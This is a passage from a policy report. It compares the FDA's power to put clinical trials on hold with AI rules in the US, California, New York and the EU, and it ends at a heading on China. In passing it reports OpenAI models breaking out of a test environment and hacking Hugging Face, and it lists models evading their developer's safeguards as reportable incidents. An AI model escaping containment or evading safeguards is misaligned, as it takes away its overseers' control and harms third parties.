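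Koblitz (2020), in *Paw Shucks*, sets out the rest of the court's reasoning. The guidance document did not need legal force, because the FDA's authority came from its hold regulations. The agency could expand on its original reasons, and it did not have to let Vanda submit contrary evidence while it reconsidered. Vanda could have put that evidence in a written request to lift the hold, and it had not used the FDA's dispute procedure either. The court largely deferred to the agency on the science. Koblitz thought the result "essentially guaranteed" from the start. *Vanda Has A Bone to Pick with FDA* (2019), an earlier post on the same blog, pointed out that a beagle study, though expensive, would probably cost less than a long lawsuit.

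Vanda later got further by negotiating. A separate partial hold had capped one of its motion sickness protocols at 90 doses. Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) reported that in October 2025 the company agreed to drop a lawsuit over its motion sickness studies as part of a wider settlement, in which the FDA promised a quick re-review. The FDA lifted the hold in December. According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness*, the agency accepted Vanda's argument that motion sickness is a brief reaction rather than a chronic condition, so a further six-month dog study was unnecessary. That month, the agency also approved tradipitant for preventing vomiting caused by motion.

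Gastroparesis patients have not benefited in the same way. In April 2026, more than seven years after the first order, a partial hold was preventing Vanda from running a 52-week safety study in them, and the company sued again. Vanda Pharmaceuticals (2026) says the FDA based the hold on the company's refusal to do the nine-month animal study and on the agency's own refusal to approve the drug for gastroparesis. Vanda argues that the FDA Modernization Act 2.0 now permits alternatives to animal tests, and that a decision about sales does not settle whether a trial may proceed. The case was still pending when the company reported its results for the quarter ending in June 2026. Judges no longer defer to agencies' readings of statutes after a 2024 Supreme Court decision, so an argument about what the law permits may do better than an attack on the FDA's science did in 2020.

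The FDA must offer a company a hearing when it refuses to approve a drug for sale, but a sponsor whose trial is on hold has no equivalent right. In August 2025 an appeals court set aside the FDA's refusal to hold a hearing on Vanda's application to market another drug as a jet lag treatment. That hearing is due to begin on 14 December 2026.

### How often the FDA imposes holds

The FDA lets most new trials start without a hold. Its drug centre received 1,410 initial INDs in fiscal year 2013 and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold in the first 30 days. The most common reasons were manufacturing and product quality, followed by problems with the clinical plan and then animal toxicology. The hold rate was about the same for rare-disease drugs as for others, and for academic sponsors as for companies.

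Holds have since become more frequent at that centre. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* counts 234 holds in 2018 and 380 in the 2022 fiscal year, 121 of them partial. These totals include holds on trials already under way, so dividing them by the number of new INDs would not give a rate comparable with the 8.9%.

Less familiar products tend to have more trouble at first review. The FDA put 126 of the 585 new INDs for cell and gene therapies from 2021 to 2023 (about 22%) on hold within 30 days, according to figures in World Pharma Today. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* found that about a quarter of INDs for plant-based drugs through 2020 ended their first review on hold or withdrawn.

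Other published figures conflict. A 2023 letter from lawmakers, published by Rep. Guthrie's office, put the average at 664 holds a year between 2017 and 2021, up from 557 in the previous five years. It also cited an estimate that the biologics centre now issued 90% of the FDA's holds. For 2022, the Pink Sheet counted 115 holds from that centre and 380 from the drug centre, which puts the biologics centre's share at roughly a quarter. The letter's claim that cell and gene therapies account for 40% of holds looks out of date, because they had 147 holds in 2018 but only 70 in 2022, about 14% of that year's total.

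Outsiders cannot easily settle such disagreements because the FDA generally may not disclose that an IND exists unless the sponsor has already made it public. They learn of individual holds mainly from company announcements.

Biotechnology companies publicly announced 33 holds on cell and gene therapies from 2020 to 2022, most often after an adverse event or a death. The FDA had lifted about 80% of them by the end of the period studied, after an average of 6.2 months. It most often asked for changes to the trial protocol. The average leaves out holds that had not ended, so the typical wait was probably longer. More than half of the 125 initial INDs held in 2013 became active within a year. The FDA has 30 days to answer a complete response, so its review can explain only a small part of these delays unless it rejects one response after another. Sponsors probably spend much of the time gathering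 data and redesigning the trial.

### What critics say about holds

In their letter, the lawmakers called holds an important tool but warned the biologics centre against using them to get more time to review a protocol. The 30-day rule makes this tempting, because if reviewers haven't finished in time, only a hold can keep a new trial from starting. Such a hold can delay the sponsor by months, even when the reviewers needed only a few more days.

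An FDA spokesperson attributed the centre's increase to "more new clinical trials for cell and gene therapies". More trials could explain a growing number of holds, but not why the FDA stops a larger share of these applications than it did of ordinary drugs in 2013. The counts alone don't show whether that difference reflects excessive caution or products that are harder to manufacture consistently and can have permanent effects.

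Sponsors also complain that they cannot tell whether the FDA treats them like everyone else. Vanda filed 18 lawsuits between 2022 and 2024 to obtain agency records, some of them about other drugs for which the FDA had waived the nine-month animal study. Vanda says that half of the suits have ended in its favour and that the FDA has missed the legal deadline for producing documents in the rest. The written explanation that the FDA owes each sponsor covers only that sponsor's trial, so it doesn't show how the FDA treated others.

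Even a partial hold can stop a drug from reaching the market. According to Alvarado (2026), *FDA places partial hold on Biohaven's epilepsy drug*, the FDA placed a partial hold on the epilepsy drug opakalim in September 2026, affecting a study that some analysts considered necessary for approval. Biohaven had sold the rights to the drug weeks earlier.

How much a hold harms patients depends on whether the drug works and whether the suspected danger is real, and nobody knows either when the regulator orders the hold. Lyfgenia, a gene therapy for sickle cell disease, went through two holds before its approval. Clinical Leader (2024) reports that the first, in 2021, followed a diagnosis of myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder that can develop into leukaemia. The second stopped treatment of patients under 18 because one of them had persistent anaemia, which turned out to come from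 an underlying genetic condition rather than the treatment. The other young patients had to wait in the meantime, although later trials added a screening test for that condition. Many patients who wait for a held drug lose less than these patients did, since the FDA estimates that about two-thirds of drugs in Phase 2 never reach Phase 3.

The FDA ran a pilot programme in 2023 and 2024 to reduce holds on cell and gene therapies. Nicole Verdun, the agency's former gene therapy chief, said the pilot succeeded, Inside Health Policy reported. Verdun is also a co-author of the published assessment, *CBER/OTP clinical hold pilot assessment for cellular and gene therapy INDs* by Tull, Boehmer and colleagues, so the favourable verdict comes partly from the official whose office was under review.

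## How can a power over single trials stop a whole class?

The FDA can halt a class of treatments only by putting every trial of it on hold, because the agency has no separate power over the class. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), each hold is an order to a sponsor. The orders to different sponsors all rest on one finding about a feature that their products share.

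The FDA can halt a whole class of trials quickly because every lawful trial of an unapproved drug is already in its files. Reviewers can use the investigational new drug applications (INDs) to identify everyone who uses a given virus or cell type, and staff can telephone each of them. Without the IND requirement, the agency would first have to find out who was running such trials, and a company that expected an order to stop would have little reason to come forward.

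### The gene therapy hold of January 2003

In the French trial behind the 2003 hold, Alain Fischer's team at the Necker Hospital in Paris treated boys with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (X-SCID), or "bubble boy" disease. Babies with X-SCID lack the white blood cells that fight infection, and without treatment they die in their first year. The team used a retrovirus to put a working copy of the faulty gene into each boy's blood stem cells. Nine of the 11 boys recovered well enough to leave hospital, and many researchers saw the trial as gene therapy's first clear success.

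In August 2002 one of the boys developed a leukaemia-like illness. That September the FDA stopped enrolment in the three American trials that most closely resembled Fischer's. Some experts thought this was an overreaction. Two of the boy's relatives had also developed cancer at an early age, according to Science (2003), so an inherited mutation might have caused his illness. An FDA advisory panel recommended letting the three trials resume because their benefits outweighed the risks, but none had restarted by January.

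The FDA heard about a second case on 20 December and announced the wider hold on 14 January, 25 days later. It could have stopped the trials in a day, but Philip Noguchi, acting director of its gene therapy office, told the New York Times that the agency knew how much damage such an action could do and wanted a thorough evaluation first (Pollack, 2003, *Gene Therapy Trials Halted*).

Some accounts of the hold mention 27 trials and others 30. The FDA stopped 27 on 14 January, and the three from September were still on hold. Together they made up about 15% of American gene therapy trials:

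| Type of US gene therapy trial | Approximate number | Status after 14 January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the French trial | 3 | On hold since September 2002 |
| Other trials putting retroviral vectors into blood stem cells | 27 | Newly on hold |
| Trials putting retroviral vectors into other cells | 30 | Outside the hold |
| Trials using other methods | 140 | Outside the hold |

The agency defined the class by how the treatment could cause leukaemia. A retrovirus inserts its gene permanently into a cell's DNA, and the cell passes the gene on when it divides. This can make the treatment last, but the new gene may also land beside a cancer-causing gene and switch it on. Blood stem cells multiply readily, and leukaemia is the uncontrolled multiplication of blood cells, so the class included only trials that combined a retrovirus with blood stem cells.

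Companies that used other viruses could carry on. Introgen, a Texas company, was in Phase 3 trials of a cancer treatment that used an adenovirus, which stays in the body only briefly. Its chief medical officer told BioWorld that the company had presented data showing that the product did not insert itself into patients' DNA.

The FDA had little evidence of harm within the class. Noguchi said the agency had "no evidence that the subjects in these 27 trials are actually at risk". It had reviewed the adverse event reports from all American trials of retroviral vectors and found no leukaemia caused by the treatment. But that review depended on researchers reporting adverse events, and their reporting had been poor. The Pennsylvania Gazette reported that researchers had filed only 39 of 691 reports of serious adverse events in gene therapy experiments on time, a figure that came out at a Senate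 hearing in February 2000.

Donald Kohn, who was running two of the halted trials, offered a stronger reason for doubt. Researchers had already used retroviruses to put genes into the stem cells of more than 100 American patients, and none had developed a cancer-like complication. Kohn suggested that gene transfer might have become more efficient. If so, the older trials were less reassuring than they looked, because most had also had little or no success as treatments. Alternatively, he suggested, something about X-SCID or the gene used to treat it made the French trial unusually dangerous, in which case the FDA had defined the class too broadly.

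The FDA did not say in its public notice which regulatory ground it was using. A finding of unreasonable risk would have been hard to reconcile with Noguchi's statement about the 27 trials. The ground of insufficient information fits better, because Third World Network quotes him as saying "there are things going on here that we really don't understand". The second French case made every sponsor's existing safety data less adequate, even if nothing had gone wrong in that sponsor's own trial. On this reading, a regulator can stop a whole class because it doesn't understand a shared mechanism.

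### Exceptions to the 2003 hold

The 2003 hold covered every disease, regardless of severity, so the FDA offered to consider exceptions for patients with fatal or life-threatening disorders who had no viable alternative. Some of the halted trials were for AIDS and cancer. The sponsor would have to tell new and previously treated patients about the two French cases and have a plan to monitor them for similar illnesses. Noguchi expected trials to resume individually as sponsors met such conditions, some perhaps before an advisory committee met on 28 February.

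For patients who had already received the treatment, monitoring was the main protection left. Doctors can stop giving someone a pill, but they could not remove the new genes from these patients' cells.

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which advised the National Institutes of Health on gene therapy, would have restricted a narrower class of trials. In February 2003 it concluded that gene transfer had contributed to both leukaemia cases. But it saw too little evidence to justify halting retroviral trials for other diseases, BioWorld reported. For X-SCID, it recommended reserving gene therapy for patients whose stem cell transplant had failed or who had no suitable donor.

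Two cases from one trial could not show whether the danger came from the disease or the method. The FDA's wider boundary was probably the better temporary choice, because the agency could narrow the class as it learned more, but no one could undo the treatment of a patient who developed leukaemia in the meantime. The wider boundary also delayed treatment for patients who were less at risk than the agency feared, including some who might not have qualified for an exception.

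The field largely accepted the hold. The American Society of Gene Therapy endorsed it, and an official of the Biotechnology Industry Organization said the FDA was "being appropriately cautious". Introgen's chief medical officer pointed out that research of this kind was almost entirely academic, so few companies had much money at stake. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a class-wide halt would fare if it covered the main products of rich companies, as it would in frontier AI.

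### Other ways to define the class

The FDA grouped trials by who ran them when it suspended the University of Pennsylvania institute's eight trials in January 2000. Its inspectors had spent two months examining the study in which Jesse Gelsinger died. The Pennsylvania Gazette reported that they found the researchers had failed to stop the study and immediately tell the agency when two earlier patients had severe toxic reactions. The team had also treated Gelsinger even though his blood ammonia level had been above the trial's limit the day before.

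In a 28-page reply, the institute admitted some lapses but denied that they had caused the death. It also said that the FDA had held full reports of the two earlier reactions for more than six months when the agency allowed the trial to continue in August 1999. If so, the FDA already had the information it needed to stop the trial and did not act on it.

Gelsinger had received an adenovirus, but the FDA did not stop every trial that used one. Introgen's adenovirus trials continued, which the company attributed to its safety data. FDA inspectors had found faults in how the institute's staff worked, so the agency could reasonably treat the institute's conduct as the danger its trials shared. The FDA's later guidance applied similar reasoning to individual investigators. If one commits serious violations or submits false information, the agency may put other studies involving that person on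 hold.

On 18 June 2025 the FDA announced action on a class of new trials defined mainly by where companies sent patients' cells, rather than by how the treatment worked. In these trials, companies send Americans' living cells to China or other "hostile countries" for genetic engineering, then infuse them back into patients. The agency said that some participants had not known about the transfer and that foreign governments might misuse their genetic data. A Justice Department rule restricted transfers of sensitive data to such countries, but it exempted clinical trials regulated by the FDA.

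The FDA announced a halt in its headline but promised "an immediate review" in the text. Companies would have to show transparency, ethical consent and domestic handling of sensitive biological material, and the FDA would block new trials that could not meet these requirements. Fierce Biotech noted in *FDA blocks new clinical trials that ship cells from US to China* that the agency gave no examples of the problems it alleged. A month later it was still unclear whether any review had begun, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FDA Joins the Data Security Program Conversation* (2025). The firm thought the FDA might carry out the policy when it reviewed trial plans and consent forms in individual investigational new drug applications (INDs).

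A press release cannot suspend a trial, so the FDA would still need to use its powers over each sponsor. The 2003 notice was also a press document, but the agency issued it alongside actual holds. The legal basis was also weaker in 2025. Poor consent is a familiar concern in drug regulation, but data security is not among the grounds for stopping a Phase 1 trial. A sponsor with properly informed patients and a safe product could reasonably have contested a hold based on data security alone.

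Congress has blocked one class of research, heritable embryo editing, without asking the FDA to assess its risks. It did so through a rider, a condition attached to the agency's annual funding. Section 734 of the agriculture and FDA portion of *119th Congress Public Law 37* bars the FDA from spending money to acknowledge an investigational new drug application (IND) for research that intentionally creates or modifies a human embryo to include a genetic change that descendants could inherit. Any such application is "deemed to have not been received", and the exemption from the ban on shipping unapproved drugs cannot take effect.

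Normally, a trial may start if the FDA stays silent for 30 days after receiving the application. But the agency never legally receives an application to edit embryos for use in patients, so the 30 days never begin. The agency also doesn't issue a hold that the sponsor could answer or ask it to reconsider. Congress did not need to write a new criminal ban on this editing, because the old ban on unapproved drugs still applies when sponsors cannot get an exemption.

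Critics object that the rider rules out good applications along with bad ones. In 2019 the House Appropriations chair, Nita Lowey, called it "a blanket denial" that ignored the merits of individual cases, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). Sanford Bishop, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the FDA's budget, had left the rider out of that year's bill but agreed to restore it after colleagues persuaded him that it was a useful safeguard until the committees that write health policy took up the question.

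The rider lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing it. A stopgap funding act for fiscal year 2027 continued the previous year's "authority and conditions", which include the rider. That funding runs out on 11 December 2026, and senators expected another temporary extension, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House has already passed a full-year bill containing the same provision. It also notes that this kind of research may not typically involve an IND. The rider does not stop laboratory work on embryos that needs no application to the FDA.

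### Trials abroad

The FDA's orders bind sponsors who need its permission, so a hold does not stop a foreign trial run outside its system. In 2003 the agency could not have suspended the French trial that had caused the alarm. It depended on Fischer to report the second case, and Noguchi praised him for doing so promptly.

A similar trial in London, run by Adrian Thrasher at the Institute of Child Health, continued through the autumn of 2002 while the three American trials were on hold. It suspended treatment only in the week of the FDA's January announcement. By then, the journal Science listed the trials in Paris and Milan as on hold too. Researchers and national authorities looking at the same evidence had made separate decisions that together amounted to something close to an international pause. If one country had disagreed, the FDA could not have ordered that country's researchers to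 stop.

The United States has indirect influence over foreign trials, because many companies want to use the results to support an American application. In 2026 the House Appropriations Committee tried to use this influence. The report accompanying its funding bill told the FDA not to consider clinical data from sites in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea when a sponsor submits them in support of an IND. The restriction would apply to applications filed at least a year after the bill became law. Newberger and colleagues write that such report language lacks the force of law, though agencies are generally expected to follow it. A company that planned to sell its drug only in China could also ignore the restriction.

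The same committee worried that companies were moving early trials to China and Australia. It asked the FDA to reduce the paperwork for first trials in people and to consider a pilot program, closer to Australia's notification system, for lower-risk drugs. So lawmakers who wanted to keep trials under American supervision were under pressure to loosen it.

### Clinics that say they are not using a drug

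A hold also has no effect on a business that never filed an IND. Doctors at the California Stem Cell Treatment Center's two clinics removed fat from a patient by liposuction, broke it down with enzymes, and spun and filtered what remained. They then gave the patient the resulting mixture of cells and debris, known as stromal vascular fraction, often on the same day. The clinics advertised it for dozens of conditions, including arthritis and Alzheimer's disease. They typically charged $8,900 per treatment and had treated thousands of people, according to the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. California Stem Cell Treatment Center, Inc* (2024).

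FDA inspectors visited in 2017 and concluded that the clinics were making and using unapproved drugs. The clinics described their work as "patient-funded investigational research" but denied that the mixture was a drug, so there was no IND for the agency to suspend. The agency had to sue in 2018 and lost at trial. The judge decided that the doctors were practising medicine, which the states regulate, and not manufacturing pharmaceuticals.

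The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision on 27 September 2024. The clinics openly sold the mixture to treat disease, which was enough to make it a drug. The judges also rejected the argument about medical practice because the FDA was regulating the product, not surgery in general.

The clinics' better argument relied on the FDA's own rules, which exempt doctors who remove tissue from a patient and put "such" tissue back during the same operation. The clinics said they returned the same cells they removed, but the FDA replied that the clinics removed fat and returned something else. The court found the wording unclear but agreed with the FDA after considering the purpose of the exemption, which was meant for procedures, such as skin grafts, that are no riskier than ordinary surgery. One of the three judges thought the text was still ambiguous and sided with the FDA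 only because its interpretation was reasonable.

The clinics also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political importance. The court saw no sudden expansion of the FDA's power, because the agency had been regulating treatments made from patients' own cells since its 1993 notice. It contrasted the case with the FDA's failed attempt to regulate tobacco. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2000 that applying drug law to tobacco would require a complete ban, which Congress clearly did not want.

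On 14 October 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the clinics' appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *California Stem Cell Treatment Center, Inc. v. United States* (2025). The FDA had needed about eight years from the first inspection to establish that it could regulate this one business. *FDA secures major win as SCOTUS lets stem cell clinic ruling stand* (2025) estimates that perhaps as many as 300 firms were selling fat-cell injections across the country. The lower court's ruling gives the FDA a strong precedent against these firms, but it still has to sue any that refuse to stop.

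## Does any AI law in force require permission to train or release a model?

None of the main AI laws in the United States, the European Union or China requires a developer to get permission before it trains a model. China does require permission before a company offers a generative AI service to the public. The European Commission can have a general-purpose model taken off the EU market after its release. No American AI statute gives an official the power to block a release or withdraw a model, although in June 2026 the government used export-control law to the same effect against two of Anthropic's models.

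An American AI developer therefore has no application on file that an official could suspend, which is the position the fat-cell clinics claimed to be in.

### The federal order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, ordering several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and defends secret government networks, decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models".

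The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. It lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together.

This looks a little like the FDA's 30-day review of a new drug trial, but the AI developer decides whether the 30-day period happens, and the order gives officials no decision to make when it ends. The test also covers only hacking, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not be enough for a model to be covered.

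Section 3(c) of the order bars officials from treating the section as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Development includes training, so officials cannot use the section to require permission to train or release a model.

The disclaimer limits only what section 3 itself authorises. Section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws, and the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's models ten days later. Under section 5, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer that thought officials were running a licensing system anyway could not sue them for breaking the order.

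Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* suggests that the President may lack the power to compel developers to take part without new legislation. Congress has passed no default ban on AI models like the one on unapproved drugs. On the day of the order, the White House science office posted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", which it called government overreach.

### The unpublished framework

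A White House official told Axios that the agencies finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The administration decided not to publish it. Officials went through a draft on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

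What outsiders know about its contents comes from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, collected these details:

- the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that neither of the last two terms had a clear definition;
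- developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, rather than an early version;
- a mixed group of officials carries out the review, with no single agency in charge; and
- models whose weights the developer publishes appear to fall outside it.

The last of these is hard to justify on safety grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release matters most for the models the framework seems to leave out.

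During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan reads this as a restriction on the developer's own staff. If that is right, it is the closest federal practice comes to limiting internal use, though it would last at most 30 days and apply only to companies that volunteer.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the President to publish the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argued that the process includes a power to deny or restrict the public's access to a model, and that a rulebook known only to the largest companies disadvantages smaller ones. Conner noted that the framework was still secret in mid-October. A drug sponsor can look up every ground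 on which the FDA may stop its trial, but a small AI company has to ask to find out whether its model is covered.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. President Trump signed the accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea and circulated the draft, according to reports gathered in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

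Unlike the June order, the accord deals with training. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers of checks in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. An internal team should confirm that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should assess it independently. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems.

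All the reports in this system go to the company's own board. If an auditor found that a training run was dangerous, the directors would decide what to do, and the accord gives no government official the right to overrule them.

The original text had no timetable. On 3 December the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs, agreed one with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates:

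| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that checks model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| The appointment of an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

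A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies had already taken or promised some of the measures. The accord does leave room for something stronger, as it includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

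### What happens to a company that refuses

The June order contains no penalty for a developer that does not share its model before launch. The accord has no stated consequences either, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), although the President called it "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, even though Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were at the lunch where the others agreed to it.

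In practice a refusal may be riskier. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, two weeks after the export-control order against Anthropic. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said publicly that the government had requested this. The government had not issued an order. Axios reported that the administration approved a wider launch on 8 July. OpenAI released the model the next day, 13 days later than planned.

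The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer, so the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The Center is a progressive critic of the administration, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" in remarks that Nolan quotes.

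The timing supports this interpretation, but it doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate, such as government contracts, and it has called for mandatory evaluations of frontier models. The government can probably get a leading company to delay a release for a few weeks, but it seems nobody has tested whether it could get a long delay, or any delay to training, in the same way.

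A request like this also gives the developer less protection than a formal order would. The FDA has to explain a hold in writing, and Vanda could take the agency to court over one. OpenAI received no order it could have challenged, and the public has no list of reasons officials may ask a company to wait.

### California, New York and Illinois

State laws do impose duties, mainly to publish and report. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first frontier AI safety law in the country, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

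SB 53's main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a cutoff known as a compute threshold. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that they must also publish a transparency report with the results of their risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model. They can release the model without waiting for anyone to review the report.

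The law also covers internal deployment, which most AI rules leave out. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to California's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's bill, *Artificial intelligence models*, makes these summaries confidential and exempts them from public records requests. The state therefore learns about models that the public has never seen, but only what their developers have concluded.

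A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* lists the incidents that count, including tampering with a model that leads to serious harm, a loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The deadlines resemble those for drug safety reports, which are 15 days for most serious unexpected reactions and 7 for deaths. But unlike the FDA, which can stop a trial in response to these reports, the Office of Emergency Services cannot stop a model.

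These definitions may leave out incidents that seriously worry people. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Whether such an event must be reported could depend on whether the models "evaded safeguards" in the law's sense.

The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that the main duties cover, and much less for the leading developers. A developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own published framework, so releasing a model with capabilities that the framework rules out could break the law. But the company writes the framework and can revise it if it publishes the change and its reasons.

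In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill stricter than SB 53 that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, published by the law firm Fisher Phillips when the legislature passed SB 53, notes that SB 53 has "no kill switch requirement" and no fixed testing regime.

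Newsom signed two more laws on 9 September 2026. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that can check AI models, and that AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests a stronger duty than this description. A register makes audits more trustworthy but doesn't by itself require a developer to pass one before releasing a model.

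Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. A company can still train and release several models between audits without getting permission.

*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that on 18 September Newsom also ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. Developers have nothing to comply with until the agencies write rules, and an agency can only write rules within the powers the legislature has given it.

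The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was close to the FDA's test for a clinical hold, although the developer would have judged its own model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely, and the amended act dropped the prohibition.

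New York's amended RAISE Act keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, while California's SB 53 allows 15 days. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted this difference when SB 53 was still a bill. The New York act applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is not yet in force.

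The federal government has tried to discourage such laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to look for grants they could withhold from states with laws the administration dislikes. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that an executive order cannot override a state statute. Bullock also thinks the best-known state safety laws would probably survive the main constitutional argument against them, that they burden trade between states. A leaked draft of the order criticised SB 53 by name, but the final version did not.

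### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the strongest power over general-purpose models in any of these laws, but Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model is placed on the market. A company can therefore train a model of any size in Europe without asking anyone for permission.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. Commission guidelines from July 2025 tell developers to estimate the total before a large pre-training run begins, so the Commission can receive the notice while the model is still in training. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the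 Commission can reject that argument, but training can continue in the meantime.

Once such a model is on the market, its developer must test it, reduce systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Developers that signed a voluntary code of practice promise an initial report within 2 days if a model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, and 10 days for a death. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that hasn't signed the code must still obey the act, but has to show in some other way that it does.

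Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The request is in effect binding, because a developer that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first demand documents and do its own evaluation of the model, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers binding commitments.

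The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the act. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, sought to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

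An Article 93 request concerns one developer's model, so the Commission, like the FDA, would have to halt a class through separate measures. The notification duty gives the Commission a list of the largest models, and a comparable list helped the FDA act quickly in 2003. But the Commission lacks the default prohibition that also helped the FDA, so a model can lawfully stay on sale until the Commission has made a case against it.

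The Commission's power is also limited by geography and by how a model is used. Withdrawing a model from the EU market doesn't stop its developer from selling it in America or training its successor there. The act's duties also generally don't apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights aren't affected. The exclusion for development ends when a model reaches the market, so the Commission could arguably demand safety measures that affect a released model's further training, though no one has tested that argument.

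The AI Act contains a close copy of the rules for starting a drug trial in Article 60, which applies to companies that want to test certain high-risk AI systems on people in real conditions before marketing them, for example a recruitment tool on real job applicants. The company must submit a plan to a national authority, and in most cases may start if the authority has not answered within 30 days. Subjects must normally give informed consent, and the authority can suspend or end the test. European lawmakers evidently thought the clinical trial model could work for AI, but they applied it to tests on identifiable people, and training a frontier model has no such participants.

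### China's gate before public release

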